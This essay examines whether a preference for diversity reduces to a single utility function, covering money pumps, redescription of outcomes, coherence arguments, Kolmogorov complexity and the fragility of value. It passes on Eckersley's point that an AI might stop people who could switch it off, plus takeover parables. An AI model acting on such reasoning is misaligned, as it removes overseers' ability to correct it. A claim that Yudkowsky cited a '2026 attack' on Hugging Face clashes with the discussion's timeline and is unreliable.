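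A more practical reply is that the agent has to choose anyway. If it founds the musical culture, an observer might say that it preferred music. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices in this way, without reference to mental states. But suppose the agent chooses M over N on Monday and N over M+ on Tuesday, while always choosing M+ over M. If every choice reveals a preference, its preferences are circular and no utility function fits them. If it breaks deadlocks consistently, for example by using the average in the table, it will act as though it had a complete ranking. But it could equally have used the maximum-music function, so an observer still couldn't tell from its behaviour that it had no preference.

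### Sure losses

The stamp collector lost money because her preferences ran in a circle. There is a similar argument against incomplete preferences. Suppose the agent has M+ and someone offers to swap it for N. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. It may then swap N for M for the same reason. But M is worse than M+, so the agent will pay to get M+ back, which leaves it where it started with less money.

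The collector wanted to make every swap, whereas this agent was only permitted to make the first two. It can protect itself by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. After swapping M+ for N, for example, it refuses to swap N for M. An agent that always follows this rule can never end up with something worse than what it had before, so it can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences.

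Broome reaches a similar conclusion about careers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone who chooses law over a good musical career has also, in effect, rejected every worse musical career, and should stick to law if one comes up later. He allows people to change their minds if they disown the earlier choice. Chang argues that choosing between options on a par can itself create a reason to stay committed to the chosen one. On these views, the right choice depends on the past. Two agents with the same preferences, both holding N, may respond differently to an offer of M because only one once had M+. Some people find that odd, but this is a much weaker objection than the charge that incomplete preferences lead to certain loss.

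### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Peter Eckersley thought that AI systems with power over people's lives should have incomplete or uncertain objectives. Eckersley (2019), *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). His argument starts from population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

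One of his examples, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, begins with a population of very happy people. Making them all happier and adding a great many people whose lives are barely worth living does not seem to make things worse. If we then give everyone the same level of welfare, only slightly above that of the added people, the equal population seems at least as good as the unequal one, provided we added enough people. Making everyone slightly happier is then clearly an improvement. The result is an enormous population whose lives are still barely worth living, and these steps imply that it is better than the original population. But many people are convinced that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of that kind. All four judgments are plausible, but no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy them all.

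Eckersley's first proposal is to leave some of the four comparisons open. At least two must be open, because if only one is, the other three settle it by transitivity. His alternative is to give the AI a probability for each comparison, as if there were one correct ranking that nobody knew. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1. At least one of them must therefore be one quarter or more. For a circle of n + 1 judgments, at least one probability must be 1/(n + 1) or more.

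An AI that leaves some comparisons open still needs a way to act. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do research to settle the question, and he admits that none of these is ideal. If the comparisons are probabilistic, the AI could act only when one option is ahead by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. He thinks learning objectives from people would not avoid the problem, because their judgments contain the same conflicts.

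The theorems show that a complete ranking must violate one of these judgments, but they don't show that an AI should refuse to violate one. Some philosophers accept that the enormous population is better. Eckersley opposes building any such answer into a powerful system because people are too uncertain and divided about which judgment to give up. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it depends on ethics and politics as well as mathematics. The version with probabilities can also turn back into a single utility function. If the AI assigns a utility function to each possible ranking, puts these functions on a common scale and maximizes their probability-weighted average, that average is its utility function.

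Eckersley also proposes two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that powerful agents whose objectives are uncertain will leave others alone unless they threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception is large, because people who can switch an AI off threaten nearly everything it might want to do. Stopping them could therefore score well under all its utility functions, even if those functions rank music and mathematics very differently.

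### The claim with its conditions

The exact claim assumes a fixed set of options and a fixed way of describing them, since a more detailed description can rescue some preferences that appear to have no utility function. It has one part for sure outcomes and one for gambles:

- **Sure outcomes:** a preference for diversity has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive and has a countable set of landmarks. The condition about landmarks holds automatically if we can number the options.
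- **Gambles:** a preference for diversity follows the expected value of a single utility function if and only if it satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. This version covers gambles with finitely many possible outcomes.

The formal reply to the objection about single-goal successors requires only one preference for diversity that meets all these conditions. The agent that maximizes the expected sum of square roots has such a preference.

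## Redescribing outcomes, and whether the claim becomes empty

Describing the options in more detail can make a preference fit a utility function when it seemed to fit none. The problem is that, with enough detail, any behaviour fits some utility function.

### Missing summer in winter

Suppose Nadia misses summer every winter and winter every summer. If the options are just "summer" and "winter", no utility function fits her preferences, because u(summer) would have to be higher than u(winter) in January and lower in July.

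John David Pressman, who writes about AI, uses this example in the essay *Varieties of Doom* and concludes that classic von Neumann-Morgenstern utility can't model boredom or novelty. But the axioms leave open what the options are. They can be *histories*, meaning whole sequences of events, instead of momentary states. Here are three histories, each lasting four half-years:

| History | Summers | Winters | Changes of season |
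|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, summer, summer, summer | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Summer, summer, winter, winter | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer, winter, summer, winter | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The number of changes is a utility function for Nadia. It ranks the alternating history highest, and she can hold this ranking in both January and July. Adding up a fixed value for each season would not work, because the last two histories both contain two summers and two winters, and she prefers the alternating one.

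Momentary states also work if they include a memory of the previous season. "Summer after winter" and "winter after summer" each get a utility of 1, while "summer after summer" and "winter after winter" get 0. Pressman proposes something similar. He credits Leonard Savage's later theory with letting us include the relevant circumstances in an outcome, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory lets us do that too.

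Pressman's stronger objection is that a utility function doesn't show where a preference comes from. He compares it to assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor runs, which do little to explain why a program behaves as it does. He suspects that boredom is a general mechanism that breaks an agent out of loops or makes it explore more when it stops learning. If so, it is misleading to list boredom next to the taste of fat as one more thing with a utility.

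He also thinks practical AI agents will need such a mechanism, and tentatively gives a 90 per cent chance that AI successors would get bored in a way we could value. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that an ideal agent could balance trying new things against using what it knows without ever getting bored, and that the wish for steady novelty is a human value. A utility function over histories can reward novelty, but whether an AI has such a function depends on how people build and train it.

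### One galaxy and a coin toss

Some people care about the chances each group gets as well as the outcomes. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina describes a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Peter Diamond had raised the same problem in 1967 about how a society should treat two people.

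Suppose two civilizations, A and B, both want a galaxy they cannot share. An agent thinks it equally good for A or B to get the galaxy, but prefers a fair coin toss between them, F, to giving it to either outright. If "A gets the galaxy" and "B gets the galaxy" are the only outcomes, this preference violates the independence axiom. To see why, let G be a gamble in which A has a 25 per cent chance of getting the galaxy and B has a 75 per cent chance.

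1. The agent prefers F to A. By independence, it prefers a half chance of F, and otherwise B, to a half chance of A, and otherwise B. The overall chances in the first gamble are those of G, and the second gamble is F. So it prefers G to F.
2. The agent also prefers F to B. By independence, it prefers a half chance of F, and otherwise F, to a half chance of B, and otherwise F. The first gamble is simply F, and the overall chances in the second are those of G. So it prefers F to G.

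It can't prefer each to the other. The proof assumes that only the overall chances matter, so a two-stage gamble is the same as a one-stage gamble with the same chances.

We can make the preference consistent with expected utility by including in each outcome how the civilization got the galaxy. Let "A outright" and "B outright" be worth 5 each, and "A after a fair toss" and "B after a fair toss" worth 6 each. The toss then has an expected utility of 6, and the agent prefers it because both of its possible outcomes are better than either outright gift.

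This description also explains why the agent doesn't need to toss again. Suppose A wins the toss, and B's supporters ask for another one because the agent prefers a toss to giving A the galaxy. With the coarse outcomes, that argument works after every toss, and the agent might go on tossing for ever. With the finer ones, giving A the galaxy is already worth 6, and a second toss adds nothing. In Machina's story, Benjamin tries the same argument, and his mother tells him that he has had his chance.

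Unlike the square-root agent, this agent is not promoting diversity. It wants each civilization to have had a fair chance.

However, this repair lets expected utility fit any ranking of these gambles that numbers can represent, so the independence axiom no longer rules anything out. Let p be the chance that A had of winning, and let the galaxy be worth 5 + 4p(1 − p) whoever wins. A fair toss scores 6, a 90 per cent chance for A scores 5.36, and a certainty for either side scores 5. Both outcomes of a gamble have the same p and therefore the same utility, which is also the gamble's expected utility. We could produce any other such ranking by replacing 4p(1 − p) with a different formula.

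### Any behaviour maximizes something

The stamp collector who trades in circles can use the same defence. She pays thirty cents to end up with the stamp she started with, but perhaps she enjoys getting B after C and A after B. Travellers often pay to end up where they started. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer isn't worried, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back.

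In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah applies this kind of redescription to every agent. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines which action a it takes after any history h of observations and actions. Shah defines U(h,a) as 1 if the policy selects action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows its policy gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum. So every agent, even a robot that twitches at random, maximizes a utility function defined this way.

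A commenter on Shah's essay, who had co-written an earlier paper using the construction, pointed out that it needs a correction. Suppose a robot's policy is to take three steps, the last off a cliff. If it follows the policy, it scores 3 and its history ends. If it stops at the edge, it loses one point but survives, and it can earn a point for every later action that its policy prescribes, so it could easily end up with more than 3. To prevent this, the function must give the robot 0 for every step after its first departure from the policy. Stopping at the edge then scores 2, so walking off the cliff is best. Shah replied that he had been assuming a history that never ends, in which case either version of the function works.

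In economics, Zambrano (2005) had already shown that any sequence of actions could come from someone maximizing expected utility, if the observer knows nothing about that person's payoffs or beliefs. Suppose a man takes an umbrella on some days and not on others, regardless of the weather. We can say that he wants an umbrella only when it rains, and that he expected rain on exactly the days he took one.

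Alexander's robot civilization, with its quarrelling factions and monuments, also does one thing rather than another after each history. If we treat the whole civilization as an agent, it maximizes Shah's function for its own policy. So if "having a single goal" only means "maximizing some utility function", even the most varied future imaginable has a single goal, and nobody could sensibly object to a successor for having one.

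If we fix coarse outcomes in advance, the claim that every preference for diversity amounts to a single utility function can be false, as it is for Nadia's seasons and the coin toss. But if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, some function fits whatever the agent does, so we learn nothing about the agent from the fact that one exists.

Even then, the utility function fits the agent's behaviour but may not fit its preferences. The agent that puts a continuous diversity score ahead of population still has no utility function for its ranking, because a finer description gives it more options to rank without adding any landmarks. Shah's function assigns 1 to what this agent does and 0 to everything else, so it loses the agent's ranking of the alternatives. For the agent that cannot rank music and mathematics, the function adds a ranking the agent doesn't have.

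The formal reply to the objection avoids the dilemma because the square-root agent's outcomes are just divisions of matter, and we can infer a lot from its utility function about which ones it will choose.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* uses an intermediate description, in which agents value only the final state of the world. Suppose an agent can steer a galaxy from either of two starting points to a final state of music or one of mathematics, at no cost. If it chooses music from one starting point and mathematics from the other, then no function that gives the two final states different values makes both choices optimal. So requiring an agent to maximize a function of final states does constrain its behavior, though an agent that is indifferent between the two states can still choose either. But the restriction also excludes Nadia, who cares about the order of the seasons and not just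 the last one.

### Which distinctions count

Philosophers have looked for a rule that would allow the mother's distinction between outcomes but exclude the excuses. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposes that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. When the choice is between home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering. His preferences seem circular, but he explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering. If so, staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and his preferences are not circular.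 Broome's rule allows this defence only if it is rational to care about avoiding that kind of cowardice.

The rule handles the easy cases well. Fairness is a plausible reason to prefer a toss, and variety is a plausible reason to want the seasons to change. It is much harder to think of a reason for a robot to care about one exact sequence of twitches. But the rule makes the claim about utility functions depend on a theory of what is worth caring about. People who disagree about whether a fair toss has value in itself will also disagree about whether the mother is consistent. The rule is also awkward for an AI with alien tastes, since we would have to decide which of those tastes are reasonable before we could tell whether the AI had a utility function.

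James Dreier, in *Rational preference*, makes the distinctions depend on the agent's own concerns. He recognizes that if fine distinctions are always available, nobody's choices could ever show that her preferences are intransitive, because the B she turns down on one occasion is never quite the same option as the B she accepts on another. He therefore proposes asking her whether she was drawing the distinction. If Maurice never thought about cowardice and mentions it only after someone points out the circle, his preferences were circular.

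This avoids deciding which tastes are reasonable, but it makes the test depend on honest answers as well as choices. Dreier also worries about preferences that no choice could reveal. The axioms apply to every gamble over the outcomes, including one that guarantees "A after a fair toss". No fair toss guarantees a win for A, so nobody could choose that option, and we can only ask the agent how it would rank the gamble.

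People who work on AI have tried more mechanical limits. One commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* goes through three of them and finds a counterexample to each:

- We could require the function to be simple, but human values are complicated.
- We could require it to be about states of the world, but humans care about whole histories and would prevent past suffering if they could.
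- We could require that people can understand it, but an AI that worked out the values of an octopus might want something very strange to us.

The counterexamples show that each limit would exclude agents we want to include, but not that every limit is arbitrary. An engineer who wants to know how an AI will divide a galaxy can reasonably fix the outcomes as divisions of matter, and someone who worries about fairness can add how each civilization got its share. But they need to choose the description before looking at what the agent does.

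### What a utility function is still good for

Shah's argument is technically correct, and most of his critics accept it. They deny that it makes utility functions useless.

An old exchange on the forum LessWrong starts from the observation that a complicated enough utility function can represent any set of preferences. One commenter replied that the whole point of the concept is simplicity, and that for an agent with messy preferences it is better to talk about a set of preferences or a toolkit. Another answered that a general model is still useful for comparing agents or studying the parts of an agent that don't depend on what it wants. A third thought that a utility function should be coherent but could be complex. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky similarly points out that a utility function can have any number of terms.

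I find the disagreement easier to assess with a count, which Shah himself supplies in a later comment.

A full list of an agent's choices between pairs of N outcomes has N(N − 1)/2 entries, while a utility function has only N numbers. For the 91 ways to divide 12 units of matter, a utility function replaces 4,095 choices with 91 numbers, and the square-root formula generates all 91. Shah's function for an arbitrary policy gives no such reduction, because writing it down means listing what the agent would do after every history.

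Ronny Fernandez uses this difference to define goal-directedness in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He suggests that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximizing expected utility. "Best" could mean quickest. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves by working through its code by hand, but it is quicker to ask which move would help it win. "Best" could also mean shortest. To predict the twitching robot, one could write a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly, or one that models the whole universe and picks the action with the highest value of U. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing extra, so the robot is not goal-directed.

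Shah answered that this proves too much if it is meant to show that such systems are dangerous. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, yet laptops pose no risk of a takeover. He also said the definition was compatible with his essay, since he wanted people to base arguments about risk on goal-directedness and not on utility functions. Fernandez's test is enough for the question of diversity, because the square-root formula is a good way to predict the square-root agent, while Shah's function is useless for predicting Alexander's robots.

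### Pressure towards coherence

Grace instead objects that expected utility theory could make some behaviours much more likely than others even though, as Shah shows, it doesn't rule any out. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying their conversation and the other unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. An observer sees two stationary cars, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict.

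Her AI example is an assistant that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The assistant's owner now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. We could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs them inconsistently from one deal to the next, then both the assistant and the people who built it have a reason to change how it chooses.

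Grace expects such changes to leave an agent with tidier versions of the goals it already had. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on something like twelve, and is unlikely to develop a passion for one particular sequence of trades. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and notes that humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, adds that an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it, cares about the loss and can change its own preferences.

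In a comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky says his argument was about what training produces. If developers train an AI by grading the results of its actions, they will weed out strategies that run in circles, much as evolution did in animals. An AI could in theory have a very strong preference for a history full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference. He cites the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a case where AIs pursued a result effectively instead of being sidetracked by such preferences.

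Another commenter replied that this is a good argument but that it also assumes the AI cares about outcomes. He imagined a class of teenagers who trade pretend shares, don't care how much pretend money they finish with, and only want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. They would leave easy profits everywhere. Someone else answered that those teenagers would soon run out of money, and traders who wanted profits would then dominate the market.

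So competition and training can favour coherent agents even though we can't predict them from the theorems alone. This may be bad for people who value diversity. If trainers grade an AI only on where it ends up, it loses marks for every detour, including the alternating seasons that Nadia enjoys. Such training could remove a taste for variety over time along with the wasteful circles. A taste for varied final results would be more likely to survive, provided that the trainers reward it.

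### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can test whether an agent's choices fit one utility function if they fix the outcomes in advance. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this with large language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, showed the models two at a time, and made them choose the one they preferred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. Then they fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and random variation around it.

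This could easily have failed, since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues found that circular preferences became rarer as models became more capable, and that the rate was below 1 per cent for the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. Shah's construction would have fitted random answers just as well, so none of these findings follows from it.

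One weakness of the method is that it assumes the models have complete preferences, because they had to choose. When a model's answer depended on which option came first, the researchers treated the model as close to indifferent. But an agent that could not rank the two options might answer the same way, and only a test that slightly improved one of the options would separate the two cases.

In the most widely reported result, the fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticized this finding in *Randomness, Not Representation*. When they let the model answer that it had no preference between the lives, it mostly did so. A fitted function can therefore predict forced choices well and still misrepresent what a model would say if it had another option. It is also unclear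 whether answers to such questions predict how a model acts.

We can learn little about diversity from the experiment, because it compares separate outcomes. Even if we know how a model ranks ten cathedrals against ten gardens, we don't know how it ranks either against five of each. Researchers would have to include mixtures among the options to find out. They could then check whether the choices fit a sum of fixed values or something more like the sum of square roots.

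## What "single goal" can mean, and whether simplicity is the fault

Most people who object to a single-goal successor are not thinking about utility functions. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) does argue that one number should not be the sole objective, and it first discusses the diversity of people's perspectives and values. Other objectors could mean that the successor values only one kind of thing, that its goal is too simple, that it always wants more resources, that nobody else has any power, or that everything it makes is the same.

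Some of these complaints can apply without the others when we consider agents other than the paperclip maximizer. Two examples are a collector that wants 100 paperclips and gains nothing from more, and a machine that wants as much matter as possible arranged in random patterns. The table compares them with the paperclip maximizer, the square-root agent and an ordinary society.

| Reading of "single goal" | Paperclip maximizer | Collector content with 100 paperclips | Square-root diversity agent | Generator of random patterns | Society of people with many aims |
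|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One kind of thing valued | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Goal with a short description | Yes | Yes | Yes, once we define the kinds | Yes | No |
| Always wants more resources | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Some members do |
| One agent in control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uniform result | Yes | No | No | Depends how closely one looks | No |

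The paperclip maximizer has a "yes" in every row, so we cannot tell from it which row matters. The square-root agent should satisfy someone who dislikes uniform results, but not someone who dislikes having one agent in control, however varied a galaxy it builds.

A few of the entries depend on assumptions. The table assumes that the three machines that always want more have already taken over, but control depends on circumstances as well as goals, and a paperclip maximizer locked in a laboratory would control nothing. The society has no single utility function because its majorities might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, though Shah's construction would provide a function even for that. The random patterns differ in every detail, but from a distance they would all look like television static. The rows for one utility function and a short description match only because all four machines have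 fairly simple goals. They would differ for an AI whose utility function needed a very long description.

### Measuring the simplicity of a goal

The goal of maximizing paperclips might be bad because it is too simple. It can be stated in two words, and nobody could describe a good civilization so briefly. To test this explanation, we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how concisely someone writes.

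Andrey Kolmogorov published such a measure in the 1960s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million digits that repeat 01 have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits of any given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

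We can measure goals in the same way. An agent's *value complexity* is the length of the shortest full description of what it values. We can take this description to be a program that reads a description of any future and returns its utility. If several utility functions represent the same preferences, we use the one with the shortest program. The sum of square roots takes one line, even with a thousand kinds of civilization, but the program would also have to define the kinds.

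The length of the shortest program for a goal depends on the programming language. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines Kolmogorov complexity relative to one fixed language, such as LISP, and relies on the invariance theorem to justify picking any language. Suppose the shortest program for a goal takes 2,000 bits in LISP, and a LISP interpreter written in Python takes 50,000 bits. We can run the program in Python by including the interpreter, so the goal takes at most 52,000 bits in Python. The same interpreter works for every goal, so moving from LISP to Python never adds more than 50,000 bits. In general, for any two languages there is a constant c such that |K₁(s) − K₂(s)| ≤ c for every string s, where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities in the two languages.

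*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) says the constant "may be large" but stops mattering when the strings are long enough. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected complexity estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He thought this was close enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace* as if it had a single value.

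A goal like making paperclips may be much shorter than *War and Peace*, so the constant could be much larger than the goal's own complexity. We could even design the language to get the result we want. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to design a language that gives any long string we choose a very short program. The new language works like an old one, except that one code word stands for the chosen string. If the code word "1" stood for everything that humans value, human values would have a complexity of one bit. So comparing the complexity of paperclips and human values is meaningful only if we pick the language before looking at the goals.

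The length also depends on what the agent already knows. A program that specifies paperclips has to define which arrangements of atoms count, including whether a clip the size of a bridge does, because the word "paperclip" alone isn't enough. Titanium cubes are easier to specify, since the program can define them as blocks of a stated size made of atoms with 22 protons. But if an AI has a detailed model of the world that includes the concept of a paperclip, it takes only a few extra bits to point to that concept. The same is true of human values. An AI with a good model of people might need only a short instruction to want whatever those people would want after careful thought. Those who say human values are complex usually exclude this shortcut, and count the information an AI would need if it could not consult humans or study them further.

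It is hard to say where a person's model of the world stops and their values begin. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) raises the question of what would be left of a friendship if someone lost everything they knew about the friend. They might feel a flash of warmth when the friend walked in, but the feeling could soon fade without the old familiarity. A full description of what this person values would have to include much of what they know.

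### Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

Yudkowsky thinks that human values have high complexity, and that no simple rule or handful of rules sums them up. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, peace, adventure and novelty. Most of these tend to make people happy, but reducing the list to happiness would probably lose many of them. A powerful AI whose only goal was happiness would look for the most efficient way to produce it, which is more likely to be an enormous number of brains set to maximum pleasure than a free society.

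Yudkowsky attributes this complexity to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave descendants, but it produced separate desires for food, company, status and so on. People now want these things for their own sake, not as a means of having descendants.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that leaving out a single part of human value can ruin the future. His main example is boredom. An AI with almost all of our values but no desire to avoid repetition would find one superb experience and replay it forever.

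He gives two other examples. An AI might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they were about anything real. It would feel that it had made an important discovery or helped a friend without having done either. Another AI might value everything we value except subjective experience, and make genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

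Yudkowsky again replies that a superintelligence need not get bored, because an agent can explore as much as is useful without boredom. Someone new to a town might try several restaurants, keep going back to the best one, and eventually want a change even from that. An AI without boredom would have no reason to go elsewhere. Some critics answer that any agent doing science and building spaceships has to avoid getting stuck, so it would acquire something like boredom anyway. That is plausible while the agent still has useful things to learn, but not after further exploration stops being useful.

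In the small model with 12 units of matter, an agent with utility 3√a + √b + √c likes the division (10,1,1) best. The square roots act like boredom, because they make each extra unit of the same kind add less utility. If we delete these three symbols, the utility becomes 3a + b + c and the agent's favourite division becomes (12,0,0), which is a uniform galaxy instead of a mixed one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He cites Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for values to differ slightly. An AI without boredom may be a disaster even if most small changes to our values would be harmless. The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has seen is *extremal Goodhart*. Two goals may agree about ordinary options, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger range, and the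 option it finds best for the first goal may be no better for the second than a random one. He points out that this is not airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the two goals stop agreeing.

Carlsmith also has friends who would be content with repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that had no contact with reality. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, and these friends kept their views after reflection, they would in effect be paperclip maximizers from his point of view. So humans disagree about boredom with one another as well as with AIs.

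The argument's main example counts against blaming simplicity for monotony, whether or not the argument is a good forecast. The AI without boredom has nearly all of our values, so its goal takes almost as long to describe as ours, but it produces a more monotonous galaxy than the square-root agent does.

### Simple goals and varied worlds

Simplicity is the fault only if simple goals must lead to dull worlds. People who deny that simple goals have this effect often cite evolution. Organisms copy themselves with small variations, and the variants that leave more copies become more common. That short rule, combined with the large influence of Earth's geography and chance events, led to orchids, octopuses and humans.

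John Conway's Game of Life is a cleaner example because it has no outside input. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The r-pentomino, a starting pattern of only five live cells, changes unpredictably for 1,103 steps before it settles down.

These examples are weaker than they look because neither evolution nor the grid has a goal. An agent with a goal can eliminate variety that a process without one would leave in place. The square-root agent is better evidence because it creates a mixture on purpose.

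Someone who blames simplicity could reply that the variety is only superficial. Suppose a program goes through every possible future and picks the one with the highest utility. That program is a description of the best future. So if the goal, the list of options, and the rule for breaking ties are all simple, the best future also has low Kolmogorov complexity.

The reply is correct about the mathematics, but it is hard to see why a pluralist should care. The program might have to run for longer than the age of the universe, and people living in the future it picked would not find their lives less varied because that future has a short description in principle. Physicists hope that the laws of our own universe are short, and this does not make people admire coral reefs less. High complexity would be a strange thing to want anyway, because random noise has more of it than any civilization.

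### Complex goals and worthless worlds

Soares's parable in If Anyone Builds It covers the opposite case. After hearing how humans would look to a maximizer of titanium cubes, the first engineer drops the complaint about monomania. The engineer instead doubts that the AI's values will be "simple or low dimensional", which seems like good news because the engineer values complexity.

At that moment the AI they are training becomes superintelligent, burns every living thing and starts staging its puppet shows. It also destroys the young alien civilizations it finds around other stars. The puppets are vaguely human, and their dances satisfy some abstract drives that the AI learned in training. Their lines keep changing and often depend on tiny details of their surroundings, so the shows are complex in the technical sense. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself apart long ago because unfeeling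 probes could produce more shows without it.

A parable isn't evidence about what AIs will want, but it can serve as a counterexample, which only has to be possible. If complexity were what the engineer cared about, the puppet shows would be a success. They are horrifying because the AI kills everyone and nobody enjoys what it builds.

Those two features might be distracting us from a real objection to simplicity, so we can remove them, as we did for the paperclip maximizer, and compare two conscious, contented machines that harmed nobody. One fills the galaxy with identical titanium cubes, and the other fills it with identical copies of Chartres cathedral, accurate to the last pane of glass. The second goal takes far longer to describe. Yet a pluralist who had hoped for many kinds of beings and pursuits would be about as disappointed by the cathedrals as by the cubes, though some people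 would prefer the cathedrals for their beauty.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, argued in 2010 that complex values can lead to a simple future (*Timeline of Wei Dai publications*). He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus an overriding desire to fill the universe with blissful matter. While he can't fulfill that desire, the alien behaves much like anyone else. But if he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, it will fill the universe with blissful matter, even though his values are at least as complex as ours.

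### Simplicity as a warning sign

A more careful defender of the simplicity reading could admit all this and still say that a simple goal is a bad sign. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so we can't count on a clever successor to outgrow a simple one. Suppose that what pluralists care about takes a long time to describe. A short goal can include only a small part of it, and a powerful agent will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out whenever doing so helps it achieve that goal. So if we knew only that a successor had a short goal, we should expect a very bad outcome.

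The defender can reasonably reply that the square-root agent looks like an exception only because its short formula leaves "kinds of civilization" undefined. With a crude enough definition, the AI could fill a third of the galaxy with red paperclips, a third with blue ones and a third with green. A definition that ruled out paperclips, puppet shows and everything else we would hate might have to describe conscious beings with lives worth living, and could be nearly as long as a description of human values.

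This is a good reason to distrust any proposal to give a successor only a short goal, since short goals are likely to leave things out. But long goals leave things out too. Hardly any of the goals that take a million bits to describe have much to do with what people care about. A longer description has room for human values, but its length doesn't ensure that it includes them.

### Wei Dai's doubt

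The defence also assumes that human values are complex. In his 2011 LessWrong discussion *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, Dai doubted whether anyone had shown this. He accepted that our apparent values are complicated, but suggested that some of the complication could be mere behaviour, which we would discard if we thought about it for long enough. A person with Tourette's syndrome may swear at random without valuing it, and a gambling addict may not value the thrill that keeps him gambling.

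Another participant asked Dai whether he would discard boredom, and he said that he might. He gets bored, but he sometimes wishes he got bored less easily, and he saw no clear reason to turn the emotion into a preference. When he asked himself why a future of endlessly repeated pleasure put him off, he traced his reaction to a dislike of things that seem too easy. He suspected that this dislike came from wanting to show other people that he likes a challenge, which he didn't think was a good foundation for his actual values. He thought that we need a positive reason to turn an intuition into a preference, and that having no reason to discard the intuition isn't enough.

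One critic answered that very few possible values are simple, and that human brains are full of accidental complications. Expecting a simple summary of all this, the critic argued, would be like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai asked why we should think the complications are relevant to what we value, since that was the point in dispute.

Another critic argued that even utilitarianism is less simple than it sounds. Utilitarians have to decide what counts as a pleasure, whether two identical minds count twice, and how to compare infinite worlds. Dai conceded that this might be reason enough not to write an AI's values by hand, but he didn't think it proved that human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure maximizer.

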